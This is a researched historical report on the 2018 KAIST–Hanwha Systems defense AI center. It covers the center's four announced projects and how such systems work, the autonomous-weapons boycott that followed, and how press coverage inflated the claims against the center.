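# The KAIST–Hanwha Systems Defense AI Center of 2018: Founding and Research Agenda

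## The two founders and what they announced in February 2018

The Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence was a joint laboratory of KAIST, a state-run science and technology university in Daejeon, South Korea, and Hanwha Systems, a defense electronics company. They opened it at KAIST on 20 February 2018 and announced four projects: software to help commanders make decisions, navigation for large uncrewed submarines, aircraft training, and object tracking and recognition. Press reports presented the center as a place for developing autonomous weapons, and in April AI researchers abroad announced a boycott of KAIST. KAIST denied that it was developing such weapons. The dispute was over the center's purpose, and the earliest evidence of that purpose is the founders' own account of their plans, given before anyone had objected.

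### KAIST

The South Korean government founded KAIST in 1971 to train scientists and engineers at graduate level, with the help of a $6 million loan from the United States. The letters stood for Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology until 2008, when the university dropped the long name. Although KAIST is state-run, research contracts brought in $459 million, or three-fifths, of its budget of about $765 million in 2013. A university funded this way routinely signs agreements with outside partners, so the agreement with Hanwha Systems is, by itself, weak evidence of what the partners meant to build.

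KAIST says it hosted a state-supported center for artificial intelligence research from 1990 to 2002 and started a new AI institute in May 2017 with 66 faculty members from 18 departments and schools. KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, was a physicist who had taken office in February 2017, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Shin Sung-Chul*.

In September 2017 KAIST set up a security research institute, at first as a temporary body. KAIST's *Background and Vision* describes the institute as an open platform for working with companies, the military and the government, and as a way to overcome the limitations of existing defense research. According to KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence*, the university then signed agreements with three arms companies, each of which came with a joint research center: Hanwha Systems on 18 October 2017, the research arm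 of the ammunition maker Poongsan on 23 November, and the missile maker LIG Nex1 on 20 February 2018. It signed a memorandum with the South Korean Army on 7 March.

The center with Hanwha Systems was one of three that KAIST set up with arms manufacturers in about four months, so it is unlikely to have been a stray project by a few professors. The university had decided to do defense research and was looking for partners. But a partnership with an arms company did not necessarily mean weapons research. In October 2017 KAIST also signed a memorandum with General Atomics, the American maker of the Gray Eagle military drone, and the center they planned was for civil drones, as Shephard Media's *ADEX 2017* (2017) reported.

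### Hanwha Systems

Hanwha Systems began as part of Samsung. The Korean edition of Hanwha Systems' *Connect to the Future* (2024), a company profile, traces the business to Samsung Aerospace, founded in 1977 and designated a defense contractor a year later. Samsung moved the defense business to Samsung Electronics in 1991. In 1999, Samsung Electronics agreed on a joint venture with the French company Thomson-CSF, later renamed Thales. The venture took the name Samsung Thales in 2001. It joined Hanwha Group, one of South Korea's ten largest conglomerates, in 2015, was called Hanwha Thales for a year, and became Hanwha Systems in 2016. By the time it partnered with KAIST in 2018, the business had been doing military work for about forty years.

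Most of that work was electronics for finding targets and directing weapons. In the 1980s the company produced fire control systems, which calculate where a gun has to point, for Korean tanks and warships. In 1989 it won the contract for a prototype radar for short-range anti-aircraft missiles. From 2003 it took on combat systems for new classes of naval ship. These systems analyze several approaching threats at once, using data from the ship's sensors, and send commands to its weapons. In 2016 the company began a prototype radar for South Korea's planned fighter jet. The radar was an active electronically scanned array, which steers its beam electronically instead of by turning a dish. In 2017 the company finished a command system that shares aircraft tracks and warnings among local air-defense units, and made its first export sale of a naval combat system, for a Philippine frigate.

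Equipment of this kind sits between sensors and weapons, and the debate about autonomous weapons concerns how many of the steps between detecting something and firing at it a machine may take alone. Hanwha Systems could get into that business without a university, but it lacked AI, or at least wanted more of it. It chose AI as a core strategic business area in 2017, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Systems and Korea University Launch Industry-Academic Collaboration*.

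### The announcement

A photograph of the ceremony shows Shin and Chang Si-kweon, the chief executive of Hanwha Systems, standing next to each other and applauding. The company supplied it to the Korea Times, which ran it in April with Park's *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* and a caption that gives the date as 20 February. New Atlas' *South Korea establishes research center to develop autonomous weapons*, which credits KAIST as its source, gives the same date and the center's full English name.

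KAIST said in very general terms that the center would "contribute to research on national defense incorporating artificial intelligence." KAIST later removed its web notice of the opening, but the phrase survives in a letter of 5 March, in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organizations, asked South Korea's foreign minister to explain the center.

Jun's February report in the Korea Times, *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, cites a public relations official at Hanwha Systems. According to the official, 25 KAIST researchers would take part, and the company would send its own researchers depending on the subject under study. The official listed the four projects as priorities and said the goal was to complete "such developments by the end of the year," which left a little over ten months.

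Chang spoke mostly about business. According to Jun's report, he said Hanwha Systems would work with KAIST "to provide innovative AI technologies to our customers" and would also try to "secure technology competitiveness in global markets." He did not name the customers, but since the company made radars and combat systems, they would have been mainly the South Korean armed forces. His mention of global markets suggests exports as well.

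A second version of Chang's remark, which Park reported in April, matters more because it includes the word "weapon." Park wrote that Chang had said at the time of the opening that the company would offer customers innovative systems that combined AI with existing "weapons systems." This may well be the same sentence in a different translation, with the weapons left out of the February version. Park also wrote that the partners' press release had announced their entry into the global competition to develop autonomous arms, which would be a remarkable thing for a university to put in a release. But Jun's February report uses nearly the same phrase, about joining a global competition, as the reporter's own description and not as a quotation. The Korean text of the release would show whether the wording came from the partners or from the reporters.

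Searches in Korean and English, including under the center's Korean name (국방인공지능융합연구센터), found neither the original release nor the center's budget, its director's name or the terms of the agreement. Budgets for KAIST's partnerships were sometimes made public. Shephard Media reported a figure of $16.5 million, to last until December 2021, for the General Atomics memorandum. Without a figure for the Hanwha Systems center, its staffing is hard to interpret. The 25 researchers could have been a full-time laboratory, or professors and students who each gave it an afternoon a week.

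The missing terms matter more, because they would presumably settle who owned the software, whether KAIST's researchers could publish it, who chose the research subjects and whether the company could use the results in any product. Without them, even the division of labor is unclear. The company's official described KAIST researchers as taking part in the center's work. In April, KAIST described a smaller role, educating researchers and providing consultation, according to HeraldK's *Korea’s KAIST rebuts global boycott over alleged contribution to development of ‘killer robots’*. The two accounts can both be true, since professors who consult also participate, but they give different impressions of who was doing the development work.

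The sources also differ on when the center began. KAIST's chronology links a "Hanwha Systems-KAIST AI Defense Research Center" to the agreement of 18 October 2017, four months before the ceremony. The English edition of Hanwha Systems' *Connect to the Future* lists a "Defense Artificial Intelligence Convergence Center" with KAIST under 2018. These are almost certainly the same center, and the simplest reading is that the partners signed in October and held the public opening in February. However, the chronology's only entry for 20 February 2018 is the agreement with LIG Nex1, not the ceremony with Hanwha Systems. KAIST may have dealt with two arms companies on the same day, or someone may have listed the date under the wrong company. Either way, the plan predated the announcement, and the people who spoke in February had had months to consider how to describe it.

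### What would count as an autonomous weapon

Whether the founders had announced an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. The term usually means a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used this definition in its letter. Under it, a weapon that a person built, switched on and sent somewhere still counts as autonomous if it then chooses its own targets.

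Campaigners call three of the functions leading to an attack critical: identifying, selecting and engaging targets. If a ship's radar picks up six objects, identifying means working out what each one is, say four fishing boats and two missile boats. Selecting means deciding which of them to attack, and engaging means firing. Software can identify the objects while an officer selects and engages the targets. Under the definition above, that is not an autonomous weapon, because a human still chooses the target and fires, though the officer depends on the software to tell fishing boats from missile boats correctly. Using AI to steer the ship, maintain it or train its crew involves none of the three functions and raises fewer objections.

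Campaigners want to keep "meaningful human control" over the critical functions and over each individual attack. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it means more than having a human somewhere in the process, since a person who approves every suggestion of a machine within two seconds controls very little. Time to think, enough information to disagree and a working way to call off the attack are all plausible requirements, though people who accept the phrase can still differ over each.

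One of the center's own projects, an uncrewed submarine, shows the difficulty. Toby Walsh, the University of New South Wales professor who organized the boycott, pointed out that it was unclear how anyone could keep meaningful control of such a submarine while it was underwater and unable to communicate (Taipei Times, 2018). This hardly matters if the submarine only maps the seabed. But if it carries torpedoes, either a human approves the target before it dives, it may not fire until it is back in contact, or it fires without human approval.

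Both founders must have known the vocabulary of the autonomous weapons debate by February 2018, and KAIST certainly did. States had been discussing these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, and South Korea had taken part from the start. In 2015 it chaired a session and said it was wary of fully autonomous systems that "remove meaningful human control from the operation loop," because of malfunction, a possible gap in accountability, and ethics. A KAIST representative gave a presentation at the 2016 meeting. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reminded the foreign minister of all this in writing and sent Shin a copy.

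### How far the announcement can be trusted

The founders' quoted words do not settle the matter by this definition. The aim of contributing to defense research covers nearly everything an army might pay for. If Park has the wording right, Chang's phrase "weapons systems" ties the center's AI to weapons, so the center cannot be described as a purely civilian or academic venture. But the phrase leaves open which functions the AI would perform, since it covers both a radar that sorts its echoes with AI and leaves the firing to a crew and a missile that picks its own target.

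The founders made their February statements before anyone had accused them of anything, so they had no reason to play down the military side, as they did later. But a chief executive at an opening is talking to customers and investors, and tends to make the technology sound more impressive and closer to ready than it is. The announcement is therefore good evidence that both institutions wanted the public to connect them with military AI, and fairly good evidence of the subjects they meant to work on, but it is not evidence that anyone did the work.

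The promotional tone is easiest to check in the deadline, which can be compared with the company's past projects. Its radar for short-range anti-aircraft missiles took ten years from the prototype contract to the end of development, and the army did not have the last of them in the field until 2011, twenty-two years after the contract. The company moved faster on its fighter radar, starting work on the prototype in 2016 and showing a first one in July 2017, but the jets that were to carry it were not due until 2026. Finishing four military systems in ten months would have been unprecedented for Hanwha Systems, so the official most likely meant something smaller, such as four algorithms or four demonstrations on a laboratory computer.

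## The four research projects and how such systems work

New Atlas quoted KAIST's list of the center's projects, and the public relations official at Hanwha Systems gave Jun a shorter one.

| KAIST's wording, in New Atlas | The company official's version, in Jun's report |
|---|---|
| AI-based command and decision systems | an AI-based command system |
| composite navigation algorithms for mega-scale unmanned undersea vehicles | an AI algorithm for an unmanned sub's navigation |
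| AI-based smart aircraft training systems | an AI-based aviation training system |
| AI-based smart object tracking and recognition technology | an AI-based object-tracking technique |

The official's version lists the same four projects without the words "decision" and "recognition," which come closest to the critical functions of selecting and identifying targets. Little can be concluded from this difference, because the official, the reporters or both may have shortened the descriptions.

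No technical specification of any of the four projects has come to light, so the center's designs remain unknown. But researchers, including some at KAIST and Hanwha Systems, have published a good deal on each kind of technology. The four kinds differ widely in how close they come to a weapon that picks its own targets.

### Command and decision systems

A command and decision system takes in reports, such as a drone's video, a radar track or a patrol's radio message, and has to work out which ones concern the same thing. If a drone films three tanks north of a village and a patrol hears engines there ten minutes later, the patrol may have heard the same tanks or others. Data fusion is the step that combines the reports into a map of where everyone seems to be.

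*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) sets out the steps for such a system. Park works at South Korea's defense ministry and Kim at the Agency for Defense Development, the state's military research body. In their design, a language model extracts a unit's tasks from the written order, while other models process images, speech and sensor readings. Another model guesses where unseen enemy units are. Enemy doctrine places command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery behind hills, so the model looks for such terrain. The map shows observed units in solid lines and guessed ones in dashed lines.

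The system then generates several plans, or courses of action, and tests each one in a simulated battle against the enemy's most likely plan. In the paper's example, a battalion has to take a hill and a road from two enemy companies and a platoon, with another company behind them. The system compares the plans by their chance of success, expected damage and reliability, recommends one, and explains to the commander how it reached its predictions. Early mistakes affect every later step. If the map puts the enemy artillery behind the wrong hill, for example, the simulation will rank the plans against the wrong enemy position.

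Park and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it hard to judge how far real systems have come. Corbett wrote in *AGAMOTTO* (2026), a paper from the US Army Cyber Institute, that command platforms still lacked built-in simulation for exploring courses of action during live operations. That was eight years after the center opened, so whatever the founders hoped to finish by the end of 2018 was probably a small part of the chain. It might have resembled the model in *Automated Course of Action Evaluation for Military Decision-Making* (2024), a KAIST paper. That model uses information about the situation and simulation results to score each plan on several criteria and overall.

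All of these systems are advisory. The map helps identify targets, and the systems also help select them when the options they present include what to attack. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Weapon-Target Assignment to Support Military Decision-Making* (2025), for example, describes software that learns by trial and error which weapon to assign to which target, to help a commander decide. Park and colleagues also cite reports that the US military's Maven Smart System uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help prioritize potential targets. An officer's control over decisions based on such a list depends on how much time there is to check it.

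The adviser would become part of an autonomous weapon only if engineers let it send its preferred option to a weapon as an order, without waiting for approval. That may be a small technical change, since Hanwha Systems' naval combat systems already carried commands to a ship's weapons. But the same software could also rank evacuation routes in a flood, and Park and colleagues list distributing supplies and placing decontamination stations among its uses.

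### Composite navigation for large undersea vehicles

Satellite navigation fails underwater because seawater absorbs radio signals. A submerged vehicle has to estimate its position by adding its measured movements to its last known position, a method called dead reckoning. Errors in those measurements accumulate along the way.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. The computer adds up acceleration over time to get speed, and speed to get position, so a constant acceleration error *a* produces a position error of about ½*at*² after time *t*, at least at first. If an accelerometer is off by a thousandth of a meter per second squared, the calculated position will be off by about 180 meters after ten minutes.

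Many vehicles therefore also carry a Doppler velocity log, which bounces sound beams off the seabed and calculates speed from the change in the pitch of the echoes. Its speed readings do not drift, as Damari, Yampolsky and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Aided Advancements in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Navigation*, but they can be too high or too low by a small, constant percentage. If a log reads half a percent too high, the position error grows in proportion to the distance travelled.

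A vehicle traveling in a straight line at 2 meters per second covers 172.8 kilometers in 24 hours. Over that distance, a speed error of 0.5 percent puts it 864 meters ahead of or behind its estimated position, and a heading error of 0.1 degree puts it about 300 meters to one side. A good log can be somewhat more accurate than this. *Underwater Doppler Navigation with Self-calibration* (2015) gives a precision of 0.3 percent or better, which would reduce the 864 meters to about 520. A heading error as small as 0.1 degree is harder to achieve. Damari and colleagues describe a neural network that found the heading of a moored vessel with an average error of 0.46 degrees after two minutes, half the error of the best conventional method. Over 172.8 kilometers, that would still put the vehicle almost 1.4 kilometers off course.

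A Kalman filter is the usual tool for correcting the drift. It keeps an estimate of the position and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. When an independent measurement of position, called a fix, comes in, the filter moves the estimate toward it by the fraction

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the square of the estimate's typical error and R the square of the fix's. Along the track, P is 864² after a day. If the fix is accurate to 50 meters, R is 50² and K is 0.997, so the filter moves the estimate nearly all the way to the fix. The remaining uncertainty, the square root of (1 − K)P, is about 50 meters. The same happens across the track. If the same fix had come ten minutes into the trip, when the speed error amounted to only 6 meters, K would have been 0.014 and the filter would have all but ignored the fix.

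Acoustic beacons can provide position fixes, but only within a few kilometers, and someone has to install them. For long trips, *Geophysical Navigation for UUV without External Telemetry Systems* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2020) uses maps of the seabed instead. The vehicle adds its depth to its height above the bottom to get the water depth, then looks for places on the map with that depth. Many places may match, so a particle filter tracks many guessed positions at once, dropping those that fit the measurements badly and copying those that fit well. The paper also uses magnetic and gravity maps, which help where the bottom is flat.

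This paper is the closest published match to any of the center's projects, although it does not mention the center. Its Korean title contains the term for composite navigation. Three of its authors were at KAIST, and the fourth, Byun Seung-woo, was at Hanwha Systems, which paid for the work. Byun had earlier worked with two KAIST researchers on using seabed maps to correct drift, published as *A Comparison of Nonlinear Filter Algorithms for Terrain-referenced Underwater Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Byun, 2018).

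Jang and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, on an artificial seabed two kilometers wide. The typical error was 88 meters with dead reckoning alone, 27 meters with the seabed map, and 17 to 20 meters with all three maps, depending on the vehicle's depth. The gain looks larger than it would on a real vehicle, because the researchers made the inertial navigation poor to bring out the effect of the maps. The method also contains no neural network, so KAIST may have been accurate in not calling the navigation project "AI-based," as it did the other three.

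Navigation serves none of the three critical functions. To turn a vehicle that can determine its own position into an autonomous weapon, engineers would have to add nearly all of the weapon: torpedoes, sensors that find ships, software that identifies and selects them, and permission to fire unsupervised. Jang and colleagues mention mine clearance and anti-submarine warfare as military uses, but survey ships and pipeline inspectors need the same technique. Janes reported that Hanwha Systems and KAIST later joined a project to develop underwater search-and-rescue vehicles. The option of navigating by magnetism and gravity alone hides a vehicle from an enemy listening for sonar, but it also has a harmless use where ecological concerns rule sonar out.

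Yet this project prompted Toby Walsh's question about controlling a submarine that cannot communicate. Water blocks radio orders as well as satellite signals. Sound travels farther, but it carries little information, and a vehicle that answers gives away its position. In the example above, an officer who approves a target before departure relies on information that will be a day old when the vehicle arrives. That may be good enough for a pier, but a warship may have sailed by then and a ferry may have taken its berth.

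Better navigation makes this somewhat worse. A vehicle whose position estimate drifts has to surface now and then for a satellite fix, and while it is up it can also receive orders, including an order to call off an attack. With good composite navigation it can stay down. A navy could still make it surface on a schedule, though that would make it easier to detect, so the answer to Walsh's question depends mostly on how a navy would arm and use the submarine, rather than on the algorithm. Walsh did not object to military robots as such, and in a Reuters report carried by NDTV he named clearing minefields as a good use for them.

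### Smart aircraft training

The official's phrase "aviation training system" suggests that the trainees were to be pilots. Software can improve a flight simulator by adapting the lessons to the trainee. For example, it can assign more exercises with tight turns to a trainee who keeps losing too much speed in them. It can also provide better opponents.

Programmers have traditionally built simulated enemy aircraft by interviewing experienced pilots and turning their answers into rules, such as swerving when an enemy is close behind. These opponents are predictable, so instructors have to control many of their actions by hand, as Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) note in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*. Alternatively, the opponent can learn, either by imitating recorded pilots or by reinforcement learning, in which a program flies many simulated fights and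 earns points for doing well.

Seong and Shim (2023) did the latter at KAIST in *TempFuser*, with funding from the Agency for Defense Development. They used a commercial flight simulator that is also used for pilot training. Their program could damage an opponent inside a cone-shaped zone 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of its own aircraft. It earned points for getting the opponent into that zone, staying out of the opponent's zone, and keeping a safe altitude. Without any human demonstration, it learned to outfly simulated F-15E, F-16, F/A-18A and Su-27 fighters, some of which were better aircraft than its own.

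In a simulator, such an opponent can carry out all three critical functions against the trainee without hurting anyone. Seong and Shim's program could not yet do the same in a real aircraft, although it produces commands for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and engine, which are the controls a real fighter has. The simulator gives it the opponent's exact position and orientation, which a real aircraft would have to determine with its own sensors. The program also faces one opponent at a time, so it never has to choose a target, and it has no command for firing. Engineers would have to add these abilities and then test whether tactics from a simulator work in real flight.

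The training project still overlaps with weapons more than the word "training" suggests. According to Gorton and colleagues, winning a one-on-one fight is a central problem both for unmanned combat aircraft and for some pilot training. But a training opponent should behave like a human pilot and sometimes lose, if that teaches the trainee something, whereas a combat drone only has to win. The center's reward functions would therefore have been good evidence of what it was building, but it published none. Adaptive lessons, by contrast, serve none of the critical functions and would suit airline pilots as well as air force pilots.

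### Object tracking and recognition

A tracking system first detects objects in a single image or radar sweep, then matches them with the objects in the previous one. To do this, it predicts where each object should have moved, much as the Kalman filter does for a submarine, and searches there first. Recognition is the further step of identifying each object.

*Weighted Kernel Filter Based Anti-Air Object Tracking for Thermal Infrared Systems* (Kim and Ko, 2020), a paper from Korea University and Hanwha Systems, shows how hard this is with small drones. Kim and Ko used a military infrared camera made by Hanwha Systems, with 480 by 480 pixels and a one-degree field of view. At two kilometers, each pixel covers about seven centimeters, so a drone 30 centimeters across occupies four by four pixels. Their tracker ran at 40 frames per second, so a drone crossing the view at 20 meters per second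 would move about seven pixels between frames. That is more than its own width, so its old and new positions would not overlap.

Their tracker uses a neural network to compare a small patch around the target in the previous frame with a larger patch of the current frame, and marks the place that matches best. It keeps updating its record of the target's appearance, because a drone looks different from each angle. They trained it on 78,903 frames of drones and larger unmanned aircraft, filmed against forests, buildings and clouds.

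Infrared images have no color, so two objects of similar shape and temperature look alike, and a tracker can jump from one to the other when they cross. A drone about as warm as the hillside behind it disappears. Other trackers report an object where there is only a hot roof, or follow the right object under the wrong label. If a tracker has labeled a drone as hostile and then jumps to a bird, the label moves to the bird. This is a nuisance for a camera operator, but a gun that fires at whatever has the label would fire at the bird.

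Tracking and recognition directly help identify targets, and tracking also helps engage them, because a gun or laser has to stay pointed at a moving target. Kim and Ko name surveillance, missiles and laser weapons as military uses. Their tracker separates the target from the background but does not tell a friendly drone from a hostile one, which a weapon would need to do. Given reliable recognition, an autonomous weapon would need only a rule for selecting targets, such as "attack every drone inside this circle," and a connection to a gun that fires without human approval. Of the four projects, this one would need the least added to become an autonomous weapon, but it also has the largest number of harmless uses. *Pedestrian and Animal Recognition Using Doppler Radar Signature and Deep Learning* lists traffic monitoring, medical imaging and robotics among them.

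Tracking also provides much of the information the other three projects need. The command system needs it to fill in its map, an armed submarine would need it to find ships, and a dogfighting program in a real aircraft would need it to locate the opponent. Someone building an autonomous weapon could use all four projects, but Hanwha Systems already sold radars, combat systems and fire control, and had a separate use for each project. Neither founder's list includes a plan to combine them.

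## How the opening was reported and how KAIST answered

The claim that KAIST was building autonomous weapons comes largely from one article, Jun's February report in the Korea Times. Later writers quoted it, shortened it and combined parts that Jun had kept separate. By April the press was attributing projects to the center that neither founder had announced.

### The February reports

Jun's opening sentence described Hanwha Systems and KAIST as "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms." A few lines later, Jun defined AI arms in general as weapons "which would search for and eliminate targets without human control." The examples were a missile that adjusts its own speed and altitude and detects enemy radar in flight, unmanned submarines, and armed quadcopters, which are small drones with four rotors. Jun then listed the center's four projects, which include no missile or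 quadcopter, and the goal of finishing them by the end of the year.

The article made it easy to confuse the examples with the projects, though a careful reader can tell them apart. The list of projects comes directly after the examples, and an unmanned submarine appears in both. Much of the rest of the article is about American and Russian weapons and the campaign against them. The photograph shows a four-legged running robot made by the American company Boston Dynamics, which had no announced role in the center.

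Other February reports presented the same facts differently. The trade publication C4Defence described the four projects, the deadline and the 25 researchers in nearly the same words as Jun, but omitted the global competition, the definition and the examples, leaving a plain report of a military AI project. New Atlas worked from KAIST's announcement and quoted the four projects exactly, but its headline was "South Korea establishes research center to develop autonomous weapons." Nothing it quoted from KAIST supports that headline.

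The alarmed reading could still be right about what the founders wanted. Chang's remark about "weapons systems" supports it, and so may Park's April report, which attributes the phrase about the competition to the partners' own press release. Park may have taken the phrase from Jun's article and attributed it to the release by mistake. Or both reporters may have paraphrased the release, as reporters often do in an opening sentence. If so, the partners described their own center as an entry into autonomous arms, which would be the strongest evidence of intent so far and very hard to reconcile with KAIST's later denial.

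KAIST's English web notice makes this less likely, at least for KAIST. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted the notice in its letter to the foreign minister and would very likely have said so if the notice had mentioned autonomous arms, but it credited that claim only to "reports." The Korean release may have been bolder, particularly if Hanwha Systems wrote it. However, the company's website was as mild as KAIST's notice. An early version of the Reuters story on the boycott, carried by the Gulf Times, quotes the site's stated goal, to "accelerate research into the convergence of national defence and AI technology." The phrase about the competition is therefore somewhat more likely to be Jun's than the partners'.

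### The Campaign's letter and the boycott

The Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, wrote to Foreign Minister Kang Kyung-wha on 5 March. She asked the minister to explain the center's purpose in light of reports that it was developing autonomous weapons but, unlike the headline writers, did not claim that it was. She also asked about "the weaponization of these systems," and named as examples the two of the four projects that come closest to choosing targets: command and decision systems, and object tracking and recognition.

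Wareham then turned to South Korea's own statements under the CCW. In 2015, besides warning about the loss of meaningful human control, the government had said it was determined to promote peaceful, civilian uses of robots. It had also said it wanted robots to protect soldiers from serious risks. Wareham accepted this aim and gave the removal of improvised bombs as an example. A year earlier, South Korea's ambassador, Ahn Young-jip, had spoken of paying "due attention to ethical considerations" in the civil and military use of robots. None of these statements amounted to a ban, and a government that is "wary" of fully autonomous weapons can fund them without breaking its word. Wareham asked for national legislation to prevent their development.

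In *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor who signed the boycott letter, told Hsu what happened. Someone alerted Walsh and the Campaign to Jun's article, which Russell remembered by the headline of the South China Morning Post's reprint, *Project launched at Korean institute to develop AI weapons*. The reprint had the same text. Walsh and the Campaign both wrote to KAIST's president, and as far as Russell knew, neither received a reply. Walsh waited two weeks, then proposed a boycott and began collecting signatures. Russell wrote to Steve Kang, a former president of KAIST, who apparently knew nothing about the agreement because KAIST had made it after he left office.

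Walsh released the letter on 4 April, five days before a CCW meeting on autonomous weapons opened in Geneva. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning. Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST*, declared they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or contribute to any research project involving it. The boycott would last until Shin gave assurances, "which we have sought but not received," that the center would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control."

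This condition was narrow enough that Shin could meet it without closing the center, ending the contract with Hanwha Systems or giving up military research. The letter also changed Jun's meaning slightly. Jun had described what the partners had done as joining a competition, but Walsh and colleagues quoted the same words as the reported "goals of this Center."

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory, Crowder (2018) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Russell told Hsu that he normally had misgivings about boycotts, but thought this one appropriate because AI researchers had already taken a broad public stand against such weapons. Arkin's objection is reasonable, since the boycott included KAIST professors who had nothing to do with the center. But a boycott of the center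 alone would probably have achieved little, since there is no sign that the signatories were working with it.

### How the claims grew in April

Once the boycott was news, reporters presented Jun's general examples as the center's projects. On 5 April, Meyer (2018) reported in Fortune, in *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, that according to local news the partners wanted to finish software for missiles, submarines and quadcopters within the year. Meyer had attached the deadline for the four projects to Jun's list of examples. Hsu, in Discover magazine, also mixed the examples with the projects, but more tentatively, writing that the project "could include" the missile, submarines and quadcopters.

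Walsh told a reporter that he had heard of four projects at the center to build autonomous weapons, one of them a submarine, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018). The number and the submarine suggest that these were the four announced projects, described in more alarming terms. But Walsh did not say who had told him this, so he may have had other information. Five days later, Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) cited Korean media reports that the center was working on "AI-equipped unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters." That phrase came from Jun, who had used it to describe autonomous arms in general.

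The organizers made the same change in the press release that ended the boycott. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduced the text for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. According to the release, KAIST was reportedly joining the competition "by developing weapons" that would find and eliminate targets without human control. The rest of the sentence comes from Jun, but the organizers added "by developing weapons", which turned a definition of AI arms into a description of KAIST's work.

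In their reports on the quadcopters, Fortune, Times Higher Education and Discover all repeated the same article and misread it. The three reports therefore add no evidence about the center, but readers could reasonably have taken them for independent findings, which helps explain why the accusation seemed so well established.

The organizers' claims about Hanwha Systems were also unreliable. In the same press release, they wrote that the company built cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and are banned under an agreement joined by more than 100 countries. Defence Connect, an Australian news site, repeated the claim, and Reuters called Hanwha Systems one of two South Korean companies that made them. A company spokesman told Park that the manufacturer was Hanwha Corporation, the group's holding company.

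Norwegian records support the spokesman. Norway's Council on Ethics (2007), which advises on the state pension fund's investments, recommended excluding Hanwha Corporation because of cluster munitions, and the Norwegian government named the same company when it published its decision. The exclusion lasted from 2008 to 2021, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Decisions on exclusion and revoking of exclusion*. The fund readmitted the company after the Council on Ethics found, in its *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Hanwha Corp* (2021), that it no longer had any part in producing cluster munitions. In 2018, KAIST's partner belonged to the same group as the excluded company but did not make the weapons itself. Walsh and colleagues had come closer to this in the background note to their letter, where they referred to Hanwha Group and did not mention Hanwha Systems.

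In the press release, the organizers also described Hanwha Systems as the builder of the SGR-A1, "a fully autonomous weapon." The SGR-A1 is a sentry robot that South Korea tested on its border with the North. The organizers were wrong about the builder. Army Technology, citing the Yonhap News Agency, credits the robot to a South Korean industry team led by Samsung Techwin, a different company from Samsung Thales, the predecessor of Hanwha Systems, although Hanwha Group bought both in 2015. The robot detects intruders by heat and motion and alerts a command center, and an operator can order it to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher. It would be an autonomous weapon only if it could also fire without that order. Reports conflict on whether it can, according to Stanford CIS's *The South Korean Sentry*, so the organizers were too certain in calling it fully autonomous.

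These errors weaken the case against the company more than the case against the center. Even if Hanwha Systems had made both weapons, that would have been evidence of what the company was willing to build, not of what KAIST's researchers were working on.

### Shin's reply

KAIST first denied the accusation when Times Higher Education contacted it, before the organizers had released their letter. Shin issued a public statement on 5 April and emailed the signatories. He said he was "saddened" by the boycott and that KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots." He also said it would do no research "counter to human dignity," including research on autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. The signatories had also used the phrase "meaningful human control" in their condition.

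Shin also wrote that the center aimed to develop algorithms for "efficient logistical systems," unmanned navigation and an aviation training system. Navigation and training were also on KAIST's February list, but logistics was not. Shin did not mention the list's undersea vehicles, command and decision systems, or object tracking and recognition.

Some reports seem to show KAIST repeating the full list in April, which would make the omission trivial. The later version of the Reuters story, which the Taipei Times and NDTV carried, introduces all four projects with "The university said", just after Shin's assurances. The news site Verdict went further, writing that KAIST said the focus would "instead" be on these four subjects, as if KAIST had offered them as an alternative to weapons in reply to the boycott.

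But the early version of the Reuters story in the Gulf Times lists the same four projects in the same order and connects them with the February opening. Reuters had not yet reached KAIST or Hanwha Systems for comment at that point. The list was therefore background from February, and an editor almost certainly moved it next to Shin's reply when updating the story. The early version also includes Shin's shorter list, quoted from Times Higher Education, a few lines below the longer one. No report from April contains a new statement by KAIST that names all four projects.

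The most likely explanation for the omission is that Shin, or whoever drafted the statement, knew which projects worried the critics and left them out. The two missing projects are the same two that Wareham had named a month earlier in a letter she copied to Shin, which he may well have read. He also said in his statement that the center's research activities "do not target individual attacks," an odd expression that resembles Wareham's demand for human control "over individual attacks." This is not proof, because the phrase was common in the CCW debate. There are also innocent explanations. Shin may have been giving examples, or "logistical systems" may have been a loose name for the command project, since software that plans battles can also plan supplies.

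KAIST played down the military side in other ways. Park reported that in a press release after the boycott began, KAIST called Hanwha Systems an "IT firm," though the company's own website presented it as the country's leading supplier of command systems, guided weapons and electronic warfare. Park and New Atlas also noticed that KAIST had removed the notice of the center's opening from its website. Wareham had linked to the notice on 5 March, so KAIST probably removed it between then and early April. Neither Park nor New Atlas found out why. New Atlas had already copied the list of the center's four projects.

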